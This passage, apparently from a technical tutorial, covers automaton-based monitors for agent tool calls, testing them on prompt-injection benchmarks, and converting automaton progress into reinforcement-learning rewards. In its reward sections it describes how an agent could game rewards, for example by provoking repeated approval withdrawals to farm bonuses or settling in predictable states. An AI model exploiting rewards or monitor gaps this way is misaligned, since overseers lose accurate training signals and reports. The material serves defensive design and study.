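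Avoiding the warning may be good driving. But a refund agent whose only rule is "every refund is eventually confirmed" could satisfy it by never issuing a refund. The refund monitor prevents this because a run can reach *done* only through a refund. Its withdrawal rule still needs checking. The shop can count the runs in which the monitor detected a withdrawal and compare that number with the approval system's records. If the records show forty withdrawals and the monitor detected none, the labelling function is broken. If the records also show none, a tester has to stage some withdrawals to check the rule.

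### Held-out incidents and audits

Rules get a fairer test from incidents that nobody consulted while writing them than from the incidents they were based on. On AgentDojo, rules that Xiao and colleagues wrote without looking at the attacks reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. Rules derived from the recorded attacks reduced it to 1.7%, but they were tested on those same attacks, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to new ones. A shop could write its rules from incidents up to June and test them on incidents from July onwards.

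Even held-out incidents include only violations that somebody noticed. To find the others, reviewers have to check a random sample of the runs the monitor cleared against the policy. If 2.7% of cleared runs contain a violation, a sample of 100 has about a 94% chance of including at least one. If careful reviewers find no violations in n runs, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. They would therefore need to review about 300 runs and find no violations to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

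An audit by Yu and colleagues changed one of their main results. They had measured their gate's performance with a separate, hand-written set of rules. To check those rules, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 calls, and settled disagreements using the recorded facts where they could. They found three violations that the rules had missed: one refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card, and two exchanges of an item for itself. After they added rules for both kinds of violation, the measured violation rate of the gated shop agent rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although its behaviour had not changed. Both the gate and the original rules had missed more than half of the known violations.

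### Allowing or denying by default

The refund monitor ignores any call for which it has no proposition, a policy called *default-allow*. For example, if the agent issues $400 in store credit without approval, the monitor stays in the same state. Under *default-deny*, any call that nobody has explicitly permitted counts as a violation. If the monitor's designer forgets a tool, the result is then a false alarm or a blocked task, which somebody will notice, instead of an undetected violation. The drawback is that some legitimate work is lost.

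The drop in completed tasks can be small. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a language model wrote a list of permitted tools for each AgentDojo task. With the list, attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time and agents completed 60.1% of ordinary tasks, down from 67.1% without it. These results come from a replay that counted every blocked task as a failure. A similar tool filter, tested in live runs where the agent could adapt, allowed 6.5% of attacks and did not reduce ordinary task completion.

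A list of permitted tools can't stop the misuse of a tool that the task needs, such as a refund tool. *Sapien* compares such lists with stateful policies, which also track earlier events. On Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools that the task required, the lists blocked 32.4% of attacks and the stateful policies blocked 64.6%. The difference was much smaller on AgentDojo, where the lists blocked 83–87% and the stateful policies blocked 93–95%.

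Default-deny can also cover arguments, but this may stop the agent from completing many more ordinary tasks. One of Yu and colleagues' rules for AgentDojo's Slack tasks checked an argument that the tool didn't have, so it never blocked anything. The corrected rule blocked messages and other changes unless the user had named their target. Attacks that succeeded through a tool call fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many legitimate tasks require the agent to find the target's name by reading something, and the rule blocks these along with the attacks.

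The wording of a rule also sets a default for missing facts. "Refund only if the order is paid" and "never refund an unpaid order" mean the same thing when the payment status is known. If the status is missing, the first rule blocks the refund and the second allows it. A shop should probably deny by default for tools that move money or change records, and allow by default for lookups. When scoring finished runs, the shop can send a run with an unlisted call to a reviewer instead of recording a violation.

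### Learned judges miss violations too

A language-model judge can also miss violations, even though it can read the whole conversation and isn't limited to violations that somebody anticipated. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested such judges on τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks. Two people independently labelled 120 runs, and their labels confirmed 11 in which the agent changed a record against the policy. An ordinary judge passed 10 or 11 of these, even when given the policy or the full transcript. A stronger judge passed 6. When Im gave the stronger judge the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

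The ordinary judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the study's 2,160 runs, so it mostly repeated its mistakes, and inconsistency wasn't their cause. A check that used no model caught all 11 violations by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one happened. However, it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether the task called for a change, and a real shop wouldn't have that key. It would also accept a refund of the wrong amount if the task called for a refund.

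Judges have gaps too. A shop can list a monitor's gaps by marking the policy sentences that have no rule, but it has no similar way to list what a judge will overlook. A judge is still useful for finding missing rules. When Yu and colleagues gave theirs the full policy, it flagged 14 calls under clauses that their measuring rules did not cover. But it was wrong on plain facts in 30 of its 77 disagreements with those rules, so a person should check each case before turning it into a new rule.

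## Turning automaton progress into training reward

A monitor that only scores runs leaves the agent unchanged. When its output becomes a training reward, the agent adapts to whatever is rewarded. A designer can assign rewards to the same automaton in several ways, and these create different incentives even if the transition table is correct and the labelling function never makes a mistake.

### Four reward designs

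The refund monitor takes four transitions to get from *start* to *done*. A state's *distance to acceptance* is the number of transitions still needed: 4 for *start*, 3 for *authenticated*, 2 for *approved*, 1 for *refunded* and 0 for *done*. Dividing each distance by 4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives progress values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The *violated* state also has a progress value of 0.

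The table compares four rewards on the good run, on the bad run (in which a supervisor withdraws the approval before the payment), and on one extra cycle of approval and withdrawal. It uses no discounting, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

| Reward | Good run | Bad run | One extra cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the run ends in *done* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 per forward transition | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
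| 1 for *done*, plus potential-based shaping | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted share of satisfied rules | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |

Rewarding only acceptance is the easiest design to defend, because the best policy is the one that completes the task most often. But this reward rarely gives a signal early in training. If an agent completes the task in 1% of its runs and GRPO samples 16 runs per task, about 85% of the groups contain no successful run.

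The weighted share is Elkoussy and Perez's compliance score, here with the withdrawal rule included. It gives partial credit and can't exceed 1, so repeating a stage earns nothing. But GRPO compares runs only within a group. Suppose three runs in a group of four ask for approval after paying and score 0.70 under these rules, while the fourth is the bad run, which scores 0.87. The bad run gets the only positive advantage, so training makes it more likely.

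### Loops and unfinished tasks

A bonus for each forward transition also gives partial credit, but the agent can collect it repeatedly. The supervisor decides whether to withdraw an approval, but an agent could provoke a withdrawal by reporting that its request contained the wrong amount, then send a new request and repeat the process. Each cycle adds 0.25 to the reward, with no cap. In a 40-step run, the agent could complete 18 such cycles and still finish normally, adding 4.5 to the reward of 1 for the task.

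One remedy is to reward only progress that the automaton can't reverse. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) does this with a "progression" reward, which rewards reductions in distance to acceptance but gives nothing for a transition if a path leads back to the state it left, so no cycle can earn reward. In the refund monitor, though, this would remove the bonus for getting approval, which is probably the stage most worth teaching.

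Another remedy is to penalise lost progress. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) reward an agent when a subtask becomes complete and penalise it when the subtask becomes incomplete again. If the two amounts are equal and there is no discounting, completing and then undoing a subtask earns nothing overall. A discount factor of 0.9 makes a reward or penalty count 10% less for each step of delay. If both amounts are 0.25 and the penalty comes one step after the reward, the cycle still earns 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.025.

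Bonuses can also favour an unfinished task when no cycle is possible. In Kwon and colleagues' example, a robot must collect an orange flag and a blue flag while avoiding a yellow one. It can reach the blue flag in 10 steps but then runs out of time, or reach the orange flag in 16 steps and the blue one 4 steps later. With a bonus of 1 per flag and a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are

one flag: 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

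both flags: 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34

So the robot earns more reward by leaving the task unfinished. Adding a penalty for every step without progress made this problem worse. Of the three routes Kwon and colleagues compared, the best was then to walk straight onto the yellow flag, because this ended the episode and stopped the penalties.

They solve this by adjusting the distances during training. If too few runs succeed, the program adds a large number to the distance of the states where the agent gets stuck and of all the states further from the goal. In the example, one adjustment makes the first flag worth 1 unit of distance and the second worth 101, which nearly returns to rewarding only acceptance.

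*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) avoids setting bonuses by hand by using the automaton only to rank runs, then training a reward function on the rankings. The scores behind the rankings need to put runs in a sensible order, but their exact sizes don't matter. However, the learned reward is harder to check than a table.

### Potential-based shaping

*Potential-based shaping* gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

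F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. For the refund, the progress values can serve as potentials, so *authenticated* has 0.25 and *approved* has 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the cycle gives

approval: 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.20

withdrawal: 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.275

whole cycle: 0.20 + 0.9 × (−0.275) = −0.0475

The cycle now loses a little instead of earning 0.25. The general reason is that each potential cancels out at the next step. Over a run from s₀ to s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

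γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero when the run ends, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Later shaping rewards therefore offset the −0.0475 from the cycle. From *authenticated*, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −0.25 if the agent goes straight on, and to −0.0475 + 0.81 × (−0.25) = −0.25 if it goes round the cycle first. The cycle still lowers the agent's return because it delays the reward for finishing.

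Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the classical result as a guarantee for potentials that stay fixed over time. For an automaton, the conditions are:

- The extra reward is exactly the difference above, with the same discount factor as the task reward.
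- The potential depends on the state and not on the action. It may depend on the history of states, as *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows, so the monitor's state can determine it.
- The potential is zero at the end of every episode, including when the agent breaks a rule, stops early or reaches a step limit.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that even an inaccurate potential preserves the ordering of policies, and that a 2012 result extends this guarantee to potentials that change during training. An inaccurate potential can still slow learning by steering the agent's exploration the wrong way.

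The condition that every ending has zero potential is easy to miss, because giving *done* the highest potential seems natural. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no later step cancels a run's last potential. Suppose runs keep their final potential and there is no discounting. Stopping in *approved* then earns 0.5, finishing earns 2 (1 for the task and 1 for the potential of *done*), and a violation earns 0. An agent with less than a one-in-four chance of finishing correctly would earn more on average by stopping. With zero potential at every ending, stopping earns 0, so trying to finish cannot lower the agent's expected reward.

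But this also means the agent loses no more reward for a violation than for stopping. If the shop wants the agent to stop when it's unsure, the task reward itself needs a penalty for *violated*, because shaping can't add one without changing the guarantee it is meant to protect.

Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps nonzero potentials at the end to speed up learning. It points out that with zero final potentials, all runs that miss the goal get the same return. This is a serious problem for GRPO.

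### Why GRPO needs credit for single steps

Here are the undiscounted shaping rewards for three refund runs. The "end" column removes whatever potential is left when the agent stops.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | End | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good run | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −1 | 0 |
| Bad run | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops after approval | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | | | −0.5 | 0 |

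The total is always −Φ(*start*), which is 0 here. GRPO for language agents usually works with the return of the whole run, as in the formula that *ECOD* (2026) uses. If shaping adds the same constant c to every return in a group, the group's mean also rises by c and its standard deviation stays the same:

((rᵢ + c) − (mean + c)) / standard deviation = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

A developer could add a carefully designed potential to whole-run GRPO and leave every advantage unchanged, so the training signal would be the same as from acceptance alone.

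A small mistake with discounting does change the signal, but in a harmful way. Suppose the shaping terms use γ = 0.9 and the program then adds them up without discounting. The total becomes

−Φ(s₀) − 0.1 × (Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_T₋₁))

Each step in *approved* now carries a penalty of 0.05, while a step in *start* carries none. If every run in a group fails, the runs that failed early or never made progress tend to get the highest advantages.

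GRPO's normalisation can make such small differences very influential. If four runs earn 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of about 1.73, the same as if it had earned 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect in language-model agents that received extra reward for accurate predictions. In groups where every run failed, a tiny extra reward could provide a full-strength signal, and the agents learned to stay in predictable situations. Skipping those groups only partly fixed the problem.

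Even without this problem, a signal in failed groups may not help. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems so hard that in 89% of groups all the runs had the same outcome. Over three training runs, accuracy rose by 0.026 on average with outcome reward alone but fell by 0.017 when a reward for progress was added. One bad training run accounts for most of the difference, so this is weak evidence that progress rewards do harm. The result does suggest that progress rewards need a reliable measure of progress, since the model used to estimate it solved only 13% of the tested problems. An automaton with accurate labels may measure progress better.

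To use shaping, GRPO has to give different steps different credit. One way is to credit each step with the rewards that follow it. If the outcome reward R comes at the end and there is no discounting, the credit for a step taken from state s is

R − Φ(s)

The potential then estimates how well a run should turn out from that stage. In the good run, authentication gets 1, approval 0.75, the refund 0.5 and the confirmation 0.25. In the bad run, R is 0, and the largest penalty (−0.5) goes to the step where the agent read the case update and found the withdrawal. The unapproved refund gets only −0.25. Reading the update was correct, but the automaton's state moved backwards after it.

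*PGPO* (2026) instead turns one-step differences in potential into advantages, estimating the potentials from groups of runs that share a state. With the refund potentials, one-step differences would penalize the update and the forbidden refund equally, at −0.25 each. Comparing steps that different runs took at the same stage could separate the two better, because the potential would fall by the same amount in every run that reads a withdrawal.

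*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) also describes a version of GRPO for step rewards, which normalises them before computing advantages. If the program subtracts a common average from each step's reward, a run's total depends on its number of steps and the shaping terms no longer cancel. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged then no longer applies.

Whole-run rewards contain some information about individual steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that when several runs in a group begin with identical text, the shared part effectively receives the average result of those runs. If ten runs make the same first call and eight fail, training discourages that call even in the two that succeed. But long agent runs soon diverge, and two runs can reach the *approved* stage through different messages. An automaton can still match those runs by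 stage.

### Training language models with automaton rewards

*GLARE* applies automaton rewards to ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The system extracts events from the agent's runs, turns them into symbols and then into temporal-logic formulas, and compiles the formulas into automata. Transitions between automaton states provide the intermediate reward. The success rate was 12.1% higher than with ordinary GRPO and 8.1% higher than with conventional language-model judges, using 15% as much computation as the judges.

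The comparison with judges is more informative because judges also give feedback on a run's progress. It suggests that turning events into symbols before assigning reward gives a better signal than asking a model for a score. However, ALFWorld is a favourable setting because its chores have a few recognisable stages, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away, and the simulator clearly reports what each action did.

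Elkoussy and Perez used their compliance score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters. The 300 training tasks came from 15 simplified procedures with three to seven tool calls each. The researchers varied which tool played which role and sometimes added an extra call at the beginning or end, so that the model couldn't just memorise sequences. GRPO sampled 16 runs per task, and training changed only a small adapter added to the model. The reward was

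0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × correct answer + 0.25 × similarity to the gold trace

A wrong answer in the right format still received a score of 0.1 on the answer term. The similarity term was e⁻ᵈ, where d counts the edits needed to turn the agent's calls into the gold trace. A missing, extra or wrong tool counted as one edit, and the right tool with wrong arguments as half. These were the results:

| Test tasks | Correct answers, before → after | Compliance, before → after |
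|---|---|---|
| Trained procedures, new values (83) | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.564 → 0.850 |
| The same, with extra calls (100) | 12.0% → 46.0% | 0.619 → 0.769 |
| Unseen procedures (39) | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Unseen tool names (39) | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark (360) | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

On both the unseen procedures and the unseen tool names, the trained model solved 15 more of the 39 tasks, so it had learned more than a list of tool names. On benchmark procedures with no structural counterpart in training, correct answers rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. Part of the improvement on the full benchmark came from making fewer unproductive tool calls. The original model averaged 50.5 calls per task, often repeating tools without making progress, while the trained model averaged 9.1.

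The model still failed every task for only one procedure, which combines nested loops with branches. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the reward gives no useful signal if the model can't produce even part of the right trace. Partial credit helps GRPO only when some runs get further than others.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from the temporal rules. The model also learned from correct answers and from similarity to a known solution, which by itself contains the required order. Elkoussy and Perez trained only one model, with tools that did simple arithmetic. A shop could write the rules for a refund, but it would rarely have a single correct trace to compare with.

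### Rewards at three levels

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on programming and terminal tasks that have no fixed procedure. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan. A language model converts the plan into stages with conditions for entering and leaving them, in a form that the proof assistant Lean can process. As the agent works, another model call assigns each step to the current stage or to one that the plan allows next. This is effectively a finite-state monitor, with a language model supplying many of its labels. Lean or Python code checks the conditions that have definite answers, and a language-model judge decides the rest.

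Each step's reward combines three values. The *outcome* is 1 if the run passes the task's tests and −1 if it fails. The *stage* value is 1 if the stage met its exit condition and −1 if it didn't. The *call* value is −1 if the step matches a list of suspicious patterns, such as pointless repetition, and 0 otherwise. For a step with a call value of 0, the reward is

outcome + 0.5 × stage, if the run succeeded

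outcome + 0.2 × stage, if the run failed

A call value of −1 lowers the step's reward to −1, unless it is already lower. The possible rewards are therefore:

| Run and stage | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds, stage succeeds | 1.5 | −1 |
| Run succeeds, stage fails | 0.5 | −1 |
| Run fails, stage succeeds | −0.8 | −1 |
| Run fails, stage fails | −1.2 | −1.2 |

An ordinary step in a successful run always earns more than any step in a failed one, so completing stages can't make up for failing the task. Wang and colleagues also use the stage and call values only in groups where no runs succeed or at least 75% do. In all other groups, each step is rewarded only for the run's outcome, which already separates successful runs from failed ones.

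The advantages come from comparing steps within a stage. Wang and colleagues call this workflow-stage-normalized GRPO:

advantage = (step's reward − mean for the stage) / standard deviation for the stage

The mean and standard deviation are taken over all the steps that any run in the group took at that stage. A step that tries to reproduce a bug is therefore compared with other attempts to reproduce it, not with steps that edit code. Suppose four runs all fail the task, but one completes this stage, and each run spends one ordinary step on it. The successful step gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whereas whole-run GRPO would give all four runs an advantage of 0. The normalisation also amplifies the small stage reward here, so a mistaken verdict by the judge would have as much influence as a correct one.

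Wang and colleagues compared the method with outcome-only GRPO, both starting from Qwen3.5-9B. On software tasks, the model trained with outcome-only GRPO improved for 15 steps, then fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20. The model trained with the three-level reward kept improving through all 30 steps. On terminal tasks, training with the three-level reward passed the best outcome-only result within the first 30 of 80 steps. This is fairly good evidence for the method as a whole, although the comparison used one model and short training runs.

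Removing the call penalties lowered the score after 30 steps from 56.0% to 49.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Without training, the original model scored 44.0% with a plan and 42.4% without one. Neither test isolates the stage reward or the comparison within stages, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Longer training produced two models, LAR-9B and LAR-27B:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | TerminalBench 2.0 | TerminalBench 2.1 |
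|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (starting model) | 44.0% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| LAR-9B | 64.2% | 32.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (starting model) | 83.0% | 64.7% | 69.6% |
| LAR-27B | 84.2% | 68.2% | 77.3% |

These differences include whatever benefit any further reinforcement learning on such tasks would bring. The smaller model, LAR-9B, can also be compared with TMax-9B, another trained model of the same size, which scored 53.5%, 27.2% and 27.6%. LAR-9B's lead is large on software bugs but only 1.9 points on TerminalBench 2.1. At 27 billion parameters, the gains over the starting model are much smaller, except for the 7.7-point gain on TerminalBench 2.1.

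The stage reward can distinguish between failed attempts that receive the same outcome reward. On the TerminalBench task regex-chess, the original model and the versions after 40 and 80 training steps all failed, but their share of successful stages rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. After 120 steps, the model solved the task with all 5 stages successful. The total number of stages fell because each version wrote its own plan, so a rising share can come from better work or from a plan that is easier to satisfy. Here, the eventual solution suggests that at least some of the rise came from better work.

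### Whether reward teaches the state

An agent can earn reward from an automaton without keeping track of the automaton's state. For example, an agent that has learned to authenticate, get approval and pay, in that order, would do well until a supervisor withdraws an approval. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) used small artificial tasks, where the correct answer is always known, to test whether agents learn the state.

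In each task, symbols drive a hidden automaton. The agent chooses the symbol at half of the steps on average, and the environment picks one at random at the rest. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Allchin then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the automaton's state from the agent's internal activations. Separate supervised training confirmed that the same small recurrent network could represent the state, so if the probe failed, reinforcement learning hadn't made use of that capacity.

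The results depended strongly on the type of automaton. In a *permutation automaton*, no symbol ever moves two different states to the same next state, so the agent can't forget anything. An automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd is a permutation automaton, but one that remembers only the last symbol isn't, because each new symbol makes everything before it irrelevant. On newly generated automata, the probe failed for 86 of 103 permutation automata and 20 of 50 others, where failure meant recovering less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state.

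Of the 106 agents that failed to learn the state, only 2 reached at least 85% of the best achievable success rate. Most earned little reward, having learned neither the state nor the task.

Allchin explains this as a credit-assignment problem. In the even-or-odd task, a single random symbol after the agent's choice makes both final states equally likely, so the final reward contains no information about that choice unless the agent reacts to later symbols and can correct for them. Potential-based shaping gives feedback before the randomness hides the choice's effect. When the potential was the best achievable chance of success from each state, the probe's accuracy on this task rose to 30 percentage points above guessing, compared with 28 when the network was trained directly to predict the state. Real tasks rarely allow the exact calculation behind that potential, and distance to acceptance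 is a much cruder estimate of the chance of success.

The refund monitor isn't a permutation automaton, because an approval moves both *authenticated* and *approved* to *approved*, and many mistakes lead to *violated*. Allchin also derived automata from seven real process logs, including loan applications and hospital billing. None was a permutation automaton, and the agents learned all seven. This is a small sample of simplified workflows, but it suggests that ordinary business procedures are easier to learn than the worst artificial cases.

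The test with language models was small and used Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024, without written reasoning. Before any training, a probe could read part of the state in short episodes. With a five-state counter, its accuracy on the 3-billion-parameter model was 0.61 at 8 steps, against 0.20 for guessing, but close to guessing at 24 steps. Fine-tuning models to predict the state recovered only 13–25% of the possible improvement at 24 steps on counters with three or more states, and a 14-billion-parameter model did no better than one with 1.5 billion.

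Allchin then trained the 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on a seven-state counter, using six random seeds. Five runs reached roughly the best possible reward, but four of them then collapsed to below the level of random play and the fifth fell back to its earlier plateau. Allchin probed two collapsed versions and found the state still readable, so the model had kept the information but lost the ability to act well. No run combined high reward with an unreadable state. A current model that writes out its reasoning could keep track of a few stages in text, so these failures may have little bearing on a refund agent.

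A monitor can also show the agent which state it is in. In one of Allchin's hardest small tasks, the agent's reward was about 50% of the best achievable. It rose to 90% when an extra symbol revealed the state at 10% of the steps and was random noise at the others. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be a line in each tool result, such as "approval withdrawn; request a new one before paying".

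## When to use a learned process reward model instead

An automaton can reward only the stages that somebody has written down. This works for refunds, where the shop already has a procedure, but much less well for a request like "find me a good waterproof jacket under $80", because an agent can search, compare and change its mind in many sensible ways. A process reward model (PRM) can score the steps of such a run without a list of stages. However, training one requires a label for every step, and PRMs for agents differ mainly in where those labels come from.

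### Where the labels come from

People can mark each step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that PRM800K, the most widely used dataset of step labels, needed 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 mathematics problems. They instead use a language model to check every step 16 times and take the majority vote, which required roughly a million checks for about 64,000 solutions. When the researchers marked 788 steps themselves, the majority vote agreed with them on 89%, compared with 76% for a single check.

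Right and wrong steps are harder to define for agents. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and immediately goes back. Another agent moves away from its target page because it has to log in first. So researchers usually score a step by how likely the run is to succeed afterwards.

*Monte Carlo rollouts* estimate that chance directly. A program restarts the agent several times from the point just after the step, lets it finish each time and checks the results. In the version that Xi and colleagues tested, each step gets 16 rollouts and a label of 1 if any of them succeeds. If the agent has only a 10% chance of success from some point, at least one of 16 rollouts will succeed about 81% of the time, so a step that will probably lead to failure usually gets the same label as an excellent one.

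Rollouts also need an environment that the program can reset. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents send emails and delete files, which nobody can undo to try again. Sixteen rollouts that start from an approved refund could pay the customer sixteen times, so a shop would need a good simulator.

Another weakness of outcome-based labels is that a PRM trained on them can be no stricter about procedure than the outcome check behind them. Suppose the refund task counts as a success if the payment records show one $40 refund. The bad run, in which the agent pays after a supervisor has withdrawn the approval, then counts as a success, and its unapproved payment gets a high label. The PRM could even learn to prefer skipping the approval, because supervisors sometimes refuse.

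### AgentPRM's training target

AgentPRM avoids separate rollouts for each step by using its own predictions to help label complete runs. For step t, the model outputs a score Mₜ, its estimate of the chance that the run will succeed. Xi and colleagues call this *promise*. They call the change from the previous step, Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁, *progress*. Training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts each task 16 times, and the environment gives each run a final reward R between 0 and 1.
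2. The current model scores every step.
3. For each step before the last, a program computes how much the score changed: δₜ = γMₜ − Mₜ₋₁, where γ is the discount factor.
4. It adds the later changes with decreasing weights: Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with λ = 0.95.
5. The target for the step is Q̂ₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Âₜ. For the last step, the target is simply R.
6. The model is then adjusted to reduce the loss below, and the process repeats with the next batch of runs.

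loss = ½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

The two terms train the reward model to estimate promise and progress, respectively. Xi and colleagues set β, the weight on the progress term, to 1.

Take a successful refund run with four calls, and let γ be 1. Suppose the model's scores are 0.4 after the identity check, 0.6 after the approval and 0.5 after the refund. The confirmation then ends the run with a reward of 1. The changes are +0.2 for the approval, −0.1 for the refund and 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for the confirmation, so the targets are

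refund: 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.975

approval: 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.95² × 0.5 ≈ 0.956

(The example counts the final reward once. The formula as printed in the paper would add it to the model's last score, which already estimates the same reward.)

Both targets are close to 1 because the run succeeded, and in a failed run they would be close to 0. The target for the refund's progress is only 0.975 − 0.956 ≈ 0.02, so one run gives very little evidence about which call mattered. The model has to learn which calls matter from many runs that share some steps and differ in others.

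Xi and colleagues tested the scores mostly by using them to guide a search. The agent keeps eight partial runs, proposes eight actions for each, and continues with the eight highest-scoring results. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-3B on a simulated online shop (WebShop), a grid world (BabyAI) and a crafting game (TextCraft). BabyAI's are average rewards and the others are success rates:

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
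|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with an outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a model of promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gains on WebShop and TextCraft are large, even though each test had only about 100 tasks. With a smaller agent, Qwen2.5-0.5B, AgentPRM led the promise-only model by between 2 and 6 points. Labels from Monte Carlo rollouts needed 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and gave slightly worse results, perhaps partly because of the generous labelling rule. When Xi and colleagues used AgentPRM to train an agent on BabyAI and TextCraft, the agent improved more steadily than with the other reward models. All of these environments can be reset, which matters for the search too, because an agent handling real refunds for a shop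 can't try eight and keep only the best one.

### Splitting the final reward

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, train a model to divide a run's final reward among its steps. The model reads the history and the latest action, and outputs a contribution ĉₜ. Training minimises

(ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ + … + ĉ_N − R)²

so the contributions should add up to the reward that the run received. This takes ten ordinary runs per task and no restarts. However, the total doesn't determine the split. For a successful refund run of four calls, 0.25 for each call fits perfectly, but so does 1 for the confirmation and 0 for everything else.

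During training, the agent's reward for each step is that step's contribution, plus 0.5 if the environment could execute the action. On ALFWorld's household chores, the trained agent succeeded 79.1% of the time. An agent trained with the same algorithm on the final reward alone reached 73.9%, as did one trained with a PRM based on rollouts.

The most interesting result for somebody choosing between a PRM and explicit checks is that success was 77.6% whether the researchers removed the learned contributions from the reward or the bonus for executable actions. An exact check of whether the action ran was therefore about as useful as the learned model. ALFWorld's usual set of unseen chores has 134 tasks, so the full method's lead over either reduced version is about two tasks.

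The bonus could encourage an agent to prolong the task, because twenty executable actions earn 10 before discounting, while a successful run's contributions add up to about 1. The success rates suggest that this wasn't a serious problem.

### Scores from post-training

Oh and colleagues don't train a reward model at all. They compare how likely an action is under a finished model, π, and under an earlier checkpoint, π_ref:

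progress advantage = β × [log π(action) − log π_ref(action)]

A positive value means that post-training made the action more likely. Oh and colleagues prove that the value equals the action's advantage if π maximizes its training reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from π_ref. Real models only approximate that policy, and outsiders can't easily check how closely.

When this score was used to choose one of eight runs on four agent benchmarks, average success was 38.8% for Gemma4-4B and 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. Choosing at random would have given 33.1% and 54.7%, and the best trained reward model did barely better than random. The score was less useful on AgentDojo, where a single run without random sampling beat the chosen run for both models.

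The score can also predict whether a customer-service run succeeded. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, it did this better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge for three of four agents. On the retail tasks, Sonnet was better for three of four, by wide margins. The airline results come from only 50 tasks.

This is the easiest of the learned signals to set up if both checkpoints are available, but that requirement rules out most closed models. The choice of checkpoint can matter a lot. In a puzzle game where Oh and colleagues had trained the agent themselves, using the true starting checkpoint led to a successful run being picked every time, while using a related base model was only 4.1 points better than chance. They tested the score for ranking and monitoring runs, not as a training reward.

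For the refund, the main problem is that the score reflects whatever the developer rewarded in post-training. If the agent's prompt contains the shop's approval rule, a well-trained model will tend to follow it, and the score may reflect that. If the score doesn't, the shop cannot correct it.

### Milestones without fixed rules

Several methods reward explicit stages without asking a person to write the procedure. They give up different parts of what makes an automaton dependable.

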